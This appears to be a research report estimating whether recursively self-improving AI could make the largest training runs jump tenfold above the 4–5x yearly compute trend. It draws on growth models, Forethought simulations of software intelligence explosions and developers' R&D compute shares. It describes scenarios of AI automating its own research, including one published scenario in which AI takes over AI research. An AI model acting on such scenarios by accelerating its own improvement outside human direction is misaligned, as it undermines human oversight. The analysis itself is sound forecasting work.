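# Whether a Recursively Self-Improving AI Could Produce a Sudden Jump in Training Compute

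## What a jump in training compute is, and why AI might cause one

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that computers perform to train an AI model. During training, a developer runs huge numbers of examples through the model and adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its outputs, until those outputs improve. For the largest models, this process uses tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Since 2010, the training compute of leading models has grown roughly four- to fivefold every year, and much AI forecasting assumes that this rate will continue.

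That assumption could fail, because AI companies now hand a growing share of their research to AI systems. If AI improves AI, progress might speed up, and the largest training runs might suddenly grow far beyond the trend. Progress might also speed up by other means while training runs stay on trend. Distinguishing these two outcomes requires careful definitions.

### Counting the operations

Four quantities determine the training compute of a run:

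training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × duration

Peak speed is the most FLOP per second a chip can perform, and utilisation is the fraction of that peak it reaches in practice. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues write the formula this way in a guide to estimating compute. Utilisation in large runs is typically 30–50%, according to *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a nonprofit that keeps a public database of AI models. Chips fall short of their peak because they sit idle while data arrives from memory or other chips.

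Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 90 days at 40% utilisation, and each chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, so the run comes to 10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶, or about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI applies the same arithmetic to ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, and gets 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 38,000 times less. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI put above 10²⁶ FLOP. Its successor, Grok 4, is the largest known run in Epoch AI's list of key findings, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

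A second method estimates training compute from the sizes of the model and its training dataset. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the dataset, so the total is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Epoch AI prefers this method when developers publish those details, because it doesn't require a guess about utilisation. Since compute depends on both sizes, a bigger run means a bigger model, more training data, or both.

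A tenfold rise in training compute would require faster chips or more of them, because higher utilisation and longer runs would not be enough. Utilisation cannot pass 100%, so raising it from 40% gives at most a factor of 2.5. Epoch AI finds that frontier runs have lengthened by about 1.4x a year since 2020 and argues, on economic grounds, that runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of resources. Nine months is three times the 90 days of the example, so full utilisation and a nine-month run would together increase compute about 7.5-fold.

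Using more chips has been the largest source of past growth in training compute. Epoch AI attributes 40–48% of that growth to the quantity of hardware, depending on how many top models the sample includes, and its *Data on AI Models* traces most of the growth since 2010 to higher spending. The 100,000 chips in the example would have been about OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that two years later the fleet had the computing power of 1.7 million H100s.

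### The trend, and a line ten times above it

The figure of 4–5x a year comes from Epoch AI's analysis of models released up to May 2024. Training compute for all notable models since 2010 grew by 4.1x a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.7x to 4.6x. For models that ranked among the ten largest at release, it grew by 5.3x a year over the whole period, but by only about 4.2x a year after 2018. For the largest language models since mid-2020, the estimate was 5x a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, still gives 5x, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

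The analysis includes a simple check that starts from GPT-3, the largest model of May 2020, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Growth of 4x a year from there gives 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and growth of 5x gives 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's own estimate for GPT-4, 2 × 10²⁵, fits well, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because OpenAI never published the figure and the estimate relies on secondhand reporting. The analysis also could not rule out that growth had already begun to accelerate. Epoch AI recommends 4–5x as a baseline "before taking into account additional considerations such as possible bottlenecks or speed-ups", which would include self-improving AI.

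This report defines a jump, by its own convention, as a training run at least ten times as large as the trend predicts for the largest run at that date. At 4.5x a year, training compute takes about 18 months to grow tenfold (17 months at 5x, 20 at 4x), so a jump is a run that arrives about a year and a half early. In March 2023, a jump would have required between 1 × 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. No known model passed 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP until Grok-3, almost two years later.

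With a lower threshold, it would be hard to tell a jump from measurement error. Epoch AI's 90% bounds on its records are a factor of 3 in either direction for those it marks "confident", 10 for "likely" and about 31 for "speculative", the class that includes GPT-4. A tenfold excess is larger than the error on a well-documented run. If the developer kept its hardware secret, outsiders could miss a jump or infer one that never happened.

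A jump is measured against the trend line rather than the previous record, and by 2026 the two differ substantially. Extending GPT-3's figure at 4.5x a year to September 2026 gives about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times the compute used to train Grok 4. Either undisclosed runs fill that gap or the frontier has fallen below the trend. In both cases, a jump would take roughly 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, since a run of 4 × 10²⁷ would only match the trend.

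The definition also leaves open how fast the gap appears. If growth doubled from 4.5x to 9x a year and stayed there, runs would gradually pass the tenfold threshold, taking a little over three years. A gap that opens within a year or so is more worrying for forecasters.

### Physical compute and effective compute

Everything so far is about operations that chips physically perform. Much of the writing on self-improving AI concerns a different quantity, and confusing the two is probably the easiest mistake to make on this subject.

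*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. In its example, better methods cut the compute needed to match the performance of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

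If the developer in the 100,000-chip example finds a method that needs a tenth of the operations for the same result, the chips still perform 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, but the resulting model is as good as one that would have taken 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP under the old method. Effective compute has increased tenfold, while training compute has stayed the same.

The growth rate depends on which kind of compute is measured. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) combines 4.5x annual growth in physical training compute with efficiency gains of about 3x a year, so effective training compute grows more than tenfold a year. Including an informal estimate from the developer Anthropic for improvements made after the main training phase, such as tool use and better prompting, raises the figure to more than 30x. A forecaster who misread either of these larger figures as growth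 in physical training compute would expect a jump within a couple of years.

Several recent studies of runaway AI progress deliberately hold physical compute constant. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, fixes the stock of chips because he thinks compute "is unlikely to be part of the feedback loop" over the short periods in question. His effective compute measures the output of AI researchers running on those chips, which is related to the training quantity above but not the same. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, concentrate on software for a similar reason, because a developer can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Under these assumptions, an explosion would increase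 effective compute, but the largest training run could use more physical compute only if the developer took chips away from other uses.

### Recursive self-improvement

The idea that AI could build better AI goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, who argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine able to outdo any human at intellectual work could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

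The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later, and Cunningham and colleagues credit the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising it in the 2000s. They complain, fairly, that people have since used it to mean anything from a technology that contributes to its own improvement to the complete automation of AI research. In this report, it means that AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of that research. This is a matter of degree, and some of it is already happening. Good's explosion is a further claim, which fails if each new idea is sufficiently harder to find than the last, or if research runs short of something that AI cannot supply.

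### From better AI to a bigger run

The argument that self-improvement would cause a jump in physical training compute has five steps, and different evidence bears on each.

1. AI systems automate AI research. They write the code, run the experiments and, in time, decide which experiments deserve running. Developers' internal records and tests on research tasks are the evidence here. Anthropic, in figures that Chan and colleagues cite, puts the share of its research and development that AI carried out on its own, while people supervised only at a high level, at 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic produced that number about itself, so it deserves some caution.

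2. Research speeds up as a result. This does not follow automatically, because new ideas need testing and tests need chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put the condition in economic terms: if research labour and research compute are complements, so that more of one is of little use without more of the other, an abundance of AI researchers soon runs into a shortage of compute and the process fizzles. Economists test this step with growth models fitted to past research, and with measurements of how much faster AI companies now work.

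3. Better AI brings in money, better chips and better use of chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which more capable models earn more revenue, the revenue pays for more training compute, and the compute produces more capable models. At the level of a single company they regard it as self-evidently under way. Epoch AI likewise finds that revenue and funding have let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their compute faster than the world's total. That can continue only until the leading companies hold most of the total, after which they can grow no faster than chip production. Company accounts and studies of chip design and supply are what count at this point.

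4. Larger runs become possible. A developer needs enough chips working together on one model at one time. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete around 70 runs the size of GPT-4 in 90 to 100 days. That is about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly three times Grok 4, if a single run could occupy the entire site. Inventories of existing chips and forecasts of data centres and power supply settle how much further this goes.

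5. Developers choose to make larger runs. They could spend the same chips on serving customers, on experiments, or on running automated researchers. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies put a lot of compute into finding good training recipes before they commit to a long run. It adds that Grok 4, with more pretraining data than any model before it, did not seem markedly better than smaller rivals. The evidence on this step comes from theory and experiments on the returns to run size, and from how developers have divided their compute so far.

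Automation and faster research are enough to make effective compute surge, but training FLOP rise only if a developer also has the money and chips for a larger run and decides to do one. It may decide not to, because self-improvement gives it more means to do a huge run but also another attractive use for the chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a published scenario in which AI takes over AI research, projects that the leading company's total compute will grow 3.4x a year while its use shifts from pretraining, the main initial phase of training, towards running AI researchers and other work. In such a scenario, research can accelerate sharply without any jump in the compute used for the largest training run.

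Once a jump begins, it may lead to further growth in training compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists both larger training runs and recursive self-improvement as things that growing compute makes possible. If a larger run yields better AI researchers, the five steps start over from a higher level.

A sudden jump has to use chips that already exist or are already on order, unless AI can also speed up data centre construction. Epoch AI's dashboard puts the time to build a one-gigawatt data centre at about 2.1 years, and a jump is a lead of only 18 months over the trend. If a developer breaks ground on the day its research takes off, the trend will have risen more than twentyfold by the time the site opens. A jump at that date would need a training run over 200 times the size that was on trend when construction began.

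## Growth models of how better AI leads to more compute

Economists describe self-improving AI with growth models, sets of equations in which the level of one quantity, such as AI capability, determines how fast another grows. These models can show whether a feedback loop speeds up or dies out. Most are much less useful for predicting whether the speed-up takes months or decades, and a sudden jump in training compute depends on that timing.

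### Early models of adding hardware

In the fourth chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom writes that an AI project with money could add hardware fairly easily, by buying or renting more computers. He was unsure how long AI would take to get from human level to superintelligence, but he found days or weeks plausible, according to Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Nobody can build a chip factory in that time, so the extra hardware would have to exist already. A small project could find enough existing hardware more easily than today's leading developers could. To double its compute overnight at the end of 2025, OpenAI would have had to find the equivalent of another 1.7 million H100s.

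Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says about Takeoff Speeds* (2023) uses a formal economic model that includes chip research and spending on compute as well as software. In the model, AI takes over research tasks gradually, and spending on the largest training run grows faster once people notice how valuable AI is. This faster growth is an assumption about human behaviour, and it could produce a burst of training compute even if AI contributed nothing to its own improvement.

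Chan and colleagues report that frontier AI companies now deploy more capital, as a share of US GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined, so investors may already have recognised much of AI's economic potential. If so, the 4–5x growth trend in training compute already includes at least part of the boost that Davidson modelled, and a jump above that trend would need an additional cause.

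### The software loop

Cunningham and colleagues build their models from elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. If 1% more researchers produce 0.5% more new ideas, the elasticity of ideas to researchers is 0.5.

Their simplest model, from the economist Charles Jones, has a single loop, in which existing algorithms make the next improvement easier or harder to find. If 1% better algorithms raise the rate of new improvements by more than 1%, progress accelerates without extra researchers. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the corresponding figure is well below 1%, so steady progress has required ever more research effort.

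AI adds a second loop. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI finds more improvements. To get the strength of a loop, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along it, and then they add up the loops. Progress accelerates by itself if

effect of algorithms on further improvements + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on further improvements) > 1

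Suppose the first term is 0.4 and the two effects in brackets are 0.7 each. The sum is then 0.89, and growth slows over time. If the two effects are 0.8 each instead, the sum is 1.04, and growth speeds up. The numbers of chips and human researchers stay constant in both cases.

To compare this condition with data, they rearrange it into three factors:

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1

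The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They put both growth rates at about a tripling per year, so the return is 1. The index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI benchmarks into one score. Multiplying training compute by about 2.7 (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale) has been associated with a rise of about 6.5 points. They assume that better algorithms raise the score in the same way as more compute, which makes the third factor 6.5. The condition becomes 1 × g × 6.5 > 1, where g is the proportional gain in research effort per index point, so g must be above about 0.15.

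Cunningham and colleagues estimate g by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Over roughly that period, Anthropic's engineers went from no clear benefit from using Claude to a self-reported fourfold speed-up. A fourfold gain over 16 points gives a g of about 9% per point. The software loop then has a strength of 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6, well short of 1. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop even weaker.

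That conclusion depends heavily on the return to research. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. With a return of 1.9, the threshold for g falls from 0.15 to 0.08, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. Other evidence suggests a lower return. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year while algorithms improve at the old rate, the return is below 1. Outsiders cannot determine the return because developers do not publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour.

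The gain per point may also be rising. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, notes that the coding speed-up reported in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. On Epoch AI's figures, the index has been rising by 14 points a year, or about 8 points in seven months. That implies a gain of 15% per point, right at the threshold. But the newer survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which scored above Anthropic's usual trend, so the actual rise in points was larger and the gain per point smaller. The older survey also covered only heavy users. The surveys are consistent with a stronger loop, but they're too crude to establish one.

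A feedback loop above 1 might not stay above 1 either. Suppose training involves two algorithms that each take half the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI cut that algorithm's compute to zero, total efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations growth spurts and think they are very likely.

### An explosion on a fixed set of chips

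If AI does take over all AI research, whether progress accelerates depends only on the return to research, because doubling the efficiency of AI systems doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. With a return of 2, doubling research effort eventually quadruples the software's efficiency, and progress accelerates. If the return is only 0.5, doubling the effort less than doubles efficiency, and progress dwindles.

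Chan and colleagues calculate that if the return stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today within about 1.5 years of full automation. They call the data behind the estimates limited and the model stylised, and they are unsure whether AI researchers would have enough compute for their experiments.

Forethought, a research organisation, has simulated such an explosion in more detail. The simulation starts with an AI company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. The initial speed-up in software progress is far smaller, between 2x and 32x with a median of 8x, mainly because the compute for experiments stays the same. After that, each doubling of software efficiency takes more or less time than the one before, depending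 on the return to research. Forethought puts this return at 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The process ends when software approaches a ceiling, which Forethought puts between a million-fold and ten quadrillion-fold above the starting level.

The simulation gives a probability of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about 20% for more than ten years. Forethought has little confidence in the specific numbers, and the distance to the ceiling in particular involves a lot of guesswork.

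Three years of AI progress at recent rates correspond to a thousandfold increase in effective compute. The simulation holds the number of chips constant, so the entire increase comes from software, and the largest training run does not have to grow.

A rapid software explosion might even reduce the compute used in the largest training run. Forethought includes a variant in which the developer uses part of its software gains to make training runs faster, so that it can retrain models more often. Cutting a run from three months to one on the same chips reduces its compute by two-thirds. Good algorithms can make up for the missing compute, and the developer can use each generation of AI researchers sooner.

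Forethought regards constant compute as a conservative assumption and expects that compute would probably keep growing during an explosion. But growth at the old rate would only keep training runs on trend, so a jump requires better AI to raise the growth rate of compute.

### The loop from revenue to training compute

*From AGI to ASI* estimates that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5x a year and investment in hardware about 2.5x a year. Together they have increased physical compute by about 3.75x a year, close to the growth of the largest training runs. Investment accounts for roughly 70% of that growth on a logarithmic scale, so the most direct way for self-improving AI to speed up the growth of training compute would be to bring in more investment.

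Cunningham and colleagues add the loop between revenue and compute to their model as an economic loop, and assume that a developer with twice the income adds compute twice as fast. The complete condition for acceleration then has three terms:

software loop + (effect of capability on income × effect of training compute and data on capability) + gains from buying more compute for research > 1

The second term does not involve algorithms. If it exceeds 1 by itself, progress accelerates because AI pays for more compute and data. Cunningham and colleagues leave estimating the economic terms for future work. They focus on the software loop partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

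Published figures allow a rough estimate of the training compute part. The AI Futures Project finds that the leading AI developer's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the capabilities index. A 15-point rise has also gone along with a tenfold increase in training compute, so revenue has grown roughly in proportion to training compute. If each tenfold increase in compute yields a tenfold increase in revenue, and a developer spends a constant share of its revenue on compute, then compute grows at a constant percentage rate. With slightly stronger returns, that percentage rate would rise over time.

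This estimate of 1.0 is simple arithmetic on figures from two sources, and there are good reasons not to trust it. Adding the software loop's 0.6 gives a total of about 1.6, which implies that AI progress should be speeding up noticeably. But Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. Under the calibration's assumptions, a straight line means a constant growth rate. The delay between earning money and using new chips might be hiding some acceleration, but more likely the 1.0 is too high.

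Revenue and index scores rose over the same years, but capability may have caused only part of the revenue growth. Companies also learned how to use AI, developers improved their products, and more chips became available for serving customers. The AI Futures Project mentions two of the missing factors, profit margins and the share of compute that developers use to serve customers. Its series also follows whichever developer is in the lead, so it is weak evidence of what any one company would earn from a more capable model.

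The AI Futures Project expects revenue growth to slow soon, and the result changes a lot with the growth rate. The table assumes the index rises by 15 points a year.

| Revenue growth over 15 index points | Basis | Strength of the training compute loop |
|---|---|---|
| 10x | Leading developer so far, AI Futures Project | 1.0 |
| 5–7x | Median estimates of current growth, AI Futures Project | 0.7–0.8 |
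| 3x | AI companies more generally, Cunningham and colleagues | 0.5 |

Compute also doesn't closely follow revenue. Cunningham and colleagues point out that investors, not customers, provide most of the money that AI developers spend. Investors base their funding on expected revenue, sometimes years ahead, so spending can rise before capability does and collapse while capability is still improving. The assumption that twice the money buys twice the compute holds for one company in a large chip market, but fails when the biggest buyers all expand at once, because chip makers cannot simply double their output and prices rise instead.

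The loop is currently very weak for the economy as a whole. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine out of ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected AI to raise their firm's output by 0.8% over the next three years. If the index gained 45 points in that time, the economic loop's strength would be about 0.001. AI developers can have a much stronger loop because they are still small and can draw money from the rest of the economy. They cannot do that forever, since their spending would eventually become a large part of GDP and could then grow only about as fast as GDP.

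A software explosion might also bring in little money. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. AI could become extremely good at optimising code, where a computer can check the result, but improve much more slowly at work that customers would pay more for. The software loop would then accelerate but the revenue loop would not, and developers would have to fund larger training runs from other sources.

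### Loops that produce chips

Money helps only as long as someone can supply the chips, so a complete model also needs loops in which AI improves chips or makes more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) develops a general theory of such networks of loops, and Cunningham and colleagues base their models on it. The theory starts from a table of how strongly each input, such as software or hardware, speeds up the growth of each of the others. A single number, the table's dominant eigenvalue, measures the combined strength of all the loops, and growth accelerates if it is above 1.

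Feedback loops that are too weak to sustain an acceleration individually can sustain one together. Suppose software and hardware each have a loop strength of 0.6, which is too weak alone, and each also speeds up the other with a strength of 0.5. The combined strength is then 1.1, which is enough. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, Davidson and his co-authors conclude that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle trigger an intelligence explosion, even if some tasks remain hard to automate. Nobody has good data on which tasks those will be or how much they would slow progress.

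Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) splits the hardware side into two loops. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. In the chip production loop, AI and robots do all the work of building and running chip factories, including mining the raw materials. Forethought estimates how likely each loop is to accelerate after full automation, and how many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) it could add to effective compute before reaching physical limits.

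| Loop | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for growth | Typical delay | Adds physical compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 50% | about 12 orders of magnitude | months, or less for small changes to existing models | no |
| Chip technology | about 65% | about 6 | many months | yes |
| Chip production | about 80% | about 5, or 14 with all of the sun's energy | years | yes |

Forethought calls these numbers very rough, and they leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. The reasoning behind the ranking is more useful than the percentages. Historically, each doubling of hardware research produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar, a much better return than the 1.2 Forethought estimates for software. Chip production can grow without new ideas, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, and any improvement in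 the robots pushes the return above one for one. Scarce raw materials could lower the return, although innovation has more than compensated for scarcity in the past.

On these estimates, the loops that add physical compute are the slowest but the most likely to accelerate. Forethought also expects AI companies to automate software research first, because it is entirely digital and they know their own work best. Chip research depends on specialised knowledge that engineers pass on in person, and chip production requires advanced robots.

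A fast software explosion could still lead to a fast increase in chips. In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, software improves by six orders of magnitude or more within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in chip design and factory construction before software progress levels off. In another, software gains fade after about three orders of magnitude, and hardware growth starts slowly. Training compute would eventually grow enormously in both scenarios, but only the first has much chance of producing a sudden jump.

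The AI Futures Project's forecasting model cannot help decide between them, because it leaves out automated hardware research and any unprecedented speed-up in compute production. To make up for this, Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, shortens his own estimates of how long AI would take to advance after coding is automated. The model's forecasts of very fast AI progress therefore don't imply a jump in training compute.

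### How quickly an accelerating loop gets ahead of the trend

These conditions all compare a loop's strength with 1, and none includes a unit of time. A loop that barely passes this threshold accelerates in the mathematical sense, but it could take many years to get noticeably ahead of the trend.

Suppose that the largest training run is growing by 4.5x a year when a compute loop takes over, that the loop's strength stays constant, and that new compute becomes available immediately. Solving the growth equation then gives the time until the largest run is ten times as large as the old trend would predict.

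| Strength of the loop | Time until the largest run is ten times above trend |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | never |
| 1.01 | 13 years |
| 1.1 | 3.6 years |
| 1.2 | 2.3 years |
| 1.5 | 1.2 years |

Every loop in the table except the first meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, but only the strongest comes close to producing a jump within a year. There is little reason to expect the revenue loop to be that strong, since even the optimistic estimate was about 1.0. New compute also takes time to become available.

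*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines delays in the feedback loop. An AI system has to find an improvement, and then someone has to train a new model or build a new chip before the improvement can contribute to further research. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time. The usual equations leave it out and assume that each improvement speeds up progress immediately.

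When growth is faster than exponential, the standard growth equations predict that capability becomes infinite at a definite date. Few researchers believe this literally, but it makes an explosion look very abrupt. Ord shows that this prediction depends on ignoring the generation time, which is how long each trip around the loop takes. If every trip takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be faster than exponential, but capability cannot become infinite by any fixed date, however large the improvement from each trip.

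Growth becomes infinite by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Ord illustrates this with an old model by Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the chips that they improve. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings are complete after four years. The model stops working once some part of the process, such as manufacturing a new chip, can't get any faster.

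Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops, such as an AI system rewriting the software tools around it, take seconds, but those tools are only a small part of what makes AI better at research. Improving the initial training of models takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines takes decades. He expects growth to speed up while automation shortens the loops, then settle at a steady exponential rate, much faster than today's, once the loops cannot get much shorter, and finally level off.

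This limits attempts to spot an explosion early, because the returns over a limited period cannot show whether a process will explode. Suppose some measure of AI capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. Under the usual equations, this looks like the approach to an infinite spike, but Ord points out that the growth rate could just as well keep rising by the same amount every month, with no spike. The calibrations of the software and revenue loops share this weakness, since they measure the strength of a loop over a year or two but not the generation time.

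The generation time for physical compute is long. Revenue from better AI pays for data centres that take about two years to build, unless AI can speed up construction. Most of the new chips that arrive during those two years are ones companies ordered before the improvement. Even a revenue loop with a strength of 1.5 could therefore leave the largest training run close to trend for the loop's first year or more.

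Spending can react much faster, because investors do not have to wait for revenue. Epoch AI's GATE model calculates how much an economy should invest in compute if it invested optimally, given what it expects from the future. If investors suddenly become convinced that AI will automate a large part of all work, the optimal amount could rise severalfold before AI has earned anything extra. Such a change in expectations is a more plausible cause of a sudden jump than a feedback loop that needs several rounds. However, the number of chips would still be almost fixed when the money arrived, so a developer that wanted a much larger training run immediately would have to get the chips from other users or from its own other work.

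## How much larger a run could be on chips that already exist

The fastest way to make a training run larger is to move chips onto it from other work. Unlike building a data centre, this takes only a management decision and some engineering. A developer could gain more this way if it normally uses only a small share of its compute for final training runs, the ones that produce released models. OpenAI, the best-documented case, uses about a tenth of its research compute for them.

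### How developers divide their research compute

Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) and $1.8 billion on inference, mostly to serve customers. Final training runs cost about $500 million, or 10% of the R&D total. The rest went to experiments, basic research and generating training data.

Both the $5 billion and the $500 million are uncertain. The $5 billion comes from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it includes a projection for the last quarter. The reports listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years and counted $2 billion for research compute. If it meant three, the R&D total was $6 billion and final runs made up 8% of it.

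GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the year's estimated spending on final runs. Epoch AI estimated its cost from the size of the computing cluster, judged partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of these ranges gives about $390 million.

OpenAI in 2024 could have been an unusual case, so Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, looked at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu then estimated the cost of each released model:

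cost = training compute ÷ (peak speed of a chip × utilisation) × price of chip time

A simulation drew utilisation and price at random from plausible ranges 50,000 times to see how much the estimates varied. Final runs made up 12.3% of the R&D total for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share is about 12%, but this is a lower bound because the R&D total still includes the work on those models.

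Two open developers have better data, because researchers could count the chip-hours directly.

| Developer | Final runs' share of R&D compute | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 10% | Reported spending, estimated cost of runs |
| Z.ai, 2024–25 | 12% | Stock market filing, estimated cost of runs |
| MiniMax, 2024–25 | 23% | Stock market filing, estimated cost of runs |
| Allen Institute for AI, Olmo 3 | 18% | Measured chip-hours |
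| Kyutai, Moshi | under 4% | Logs of training runs |

The Olmo 3 figure comes from *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026). Final runs used 1.49 million of 8.34 million chip-hours, not counting the time spent generating training data on a separate supercomputer. The share was about half for an earlier set of models from the same institute. Morrison and colleagues attribute the drop to the growing number of training stages, each of which needs its own experiments.

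*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) draws on the logs of 3,534 training runs behind the speech model Moshi. Developing Moshi's fairly conventional language model took 6.5 times the compute of its final run, while for the much more novel main speech model the figure was about 40 times. A developer whose AI researchers keep proposing untested methods might also use an unusually small share of its compute for final runs, which would leave more chips to reassign to a larger one.

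Most of these shares measure money or chip time, not FLOP. Denain and Wu point out that chips are used less fully during experiments than during final runs, so the final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher. But chip time is the right measure for reallocation, because a chip that was half idle in an experiment would be used as fully as the others once it was moved to the final run.

### The R&D fleet in a single run

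If OpenAI had put all its R&D chips into one 90-day run in 2024, the run would have used a quarter of that year's R&D compute. All of OpenAI's final runs together used a tenth of it, so this run would have been 2.5 times as large as all of them combined.

The result is higher if the run comes at the end of the year, when the developer has more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3x a year. If a developer's fleet grows steadily at that rate, the last quarter's share of the year's compute is

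(3.3 − 3.3^0.75) ÷ (3.3 − 1) ≈ 0.37

The run would then be 3.7 times as large as all the final runs combined.

But a jump is measured by the largest single run, and GPT-4.5 used only about 8% of the R&D compute. Compared with GPT-4.5 alone, the multiples are 3.2 and 4.7. Counting chips instead of dollars gives a similar answer. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024, and R&D accounted for 74% of its compute spending that year. Running 74% of those chips for 90 days would provide 3.3 times the chip time of GPT-4.5. These are central estimates, and the uncertainty about GPT-4.5's cluster alone could change them by more than half.

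The R&D fleet would have to train one model for the entire year to reach ten times the compute of all the final runs combined. That is longer than the nine months Epoch AI considers worthwhile, and the trend in training compute would keep rising during the run.

By 2025, OpenAI could have gained more by reassigning chips. Epoch AI cites a projection that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on R&D compute that year. A quarter of that is almost six times the estimated cost of GPT-4.5, and the final run for GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5.

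### Chips that serve customers

A developer could also train on the chips it normally uses to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly evenly between R&D and inference, so using all of it would allow a run roughly twice as large as the R&D chips alone could support. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, of which $4.1 billion went to training its models, so adding its serving chips would make the largest possible run about two-thirds larger.

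A developer may not be able to move all of these chips to a training run. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and that the developers may have no operational control over the chips used for this. Those chips make up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab, by contrast, have parent companies with many more chips than the labs use. Google could enlarge a run with chips that it now uses for advertising or rents to other companies.

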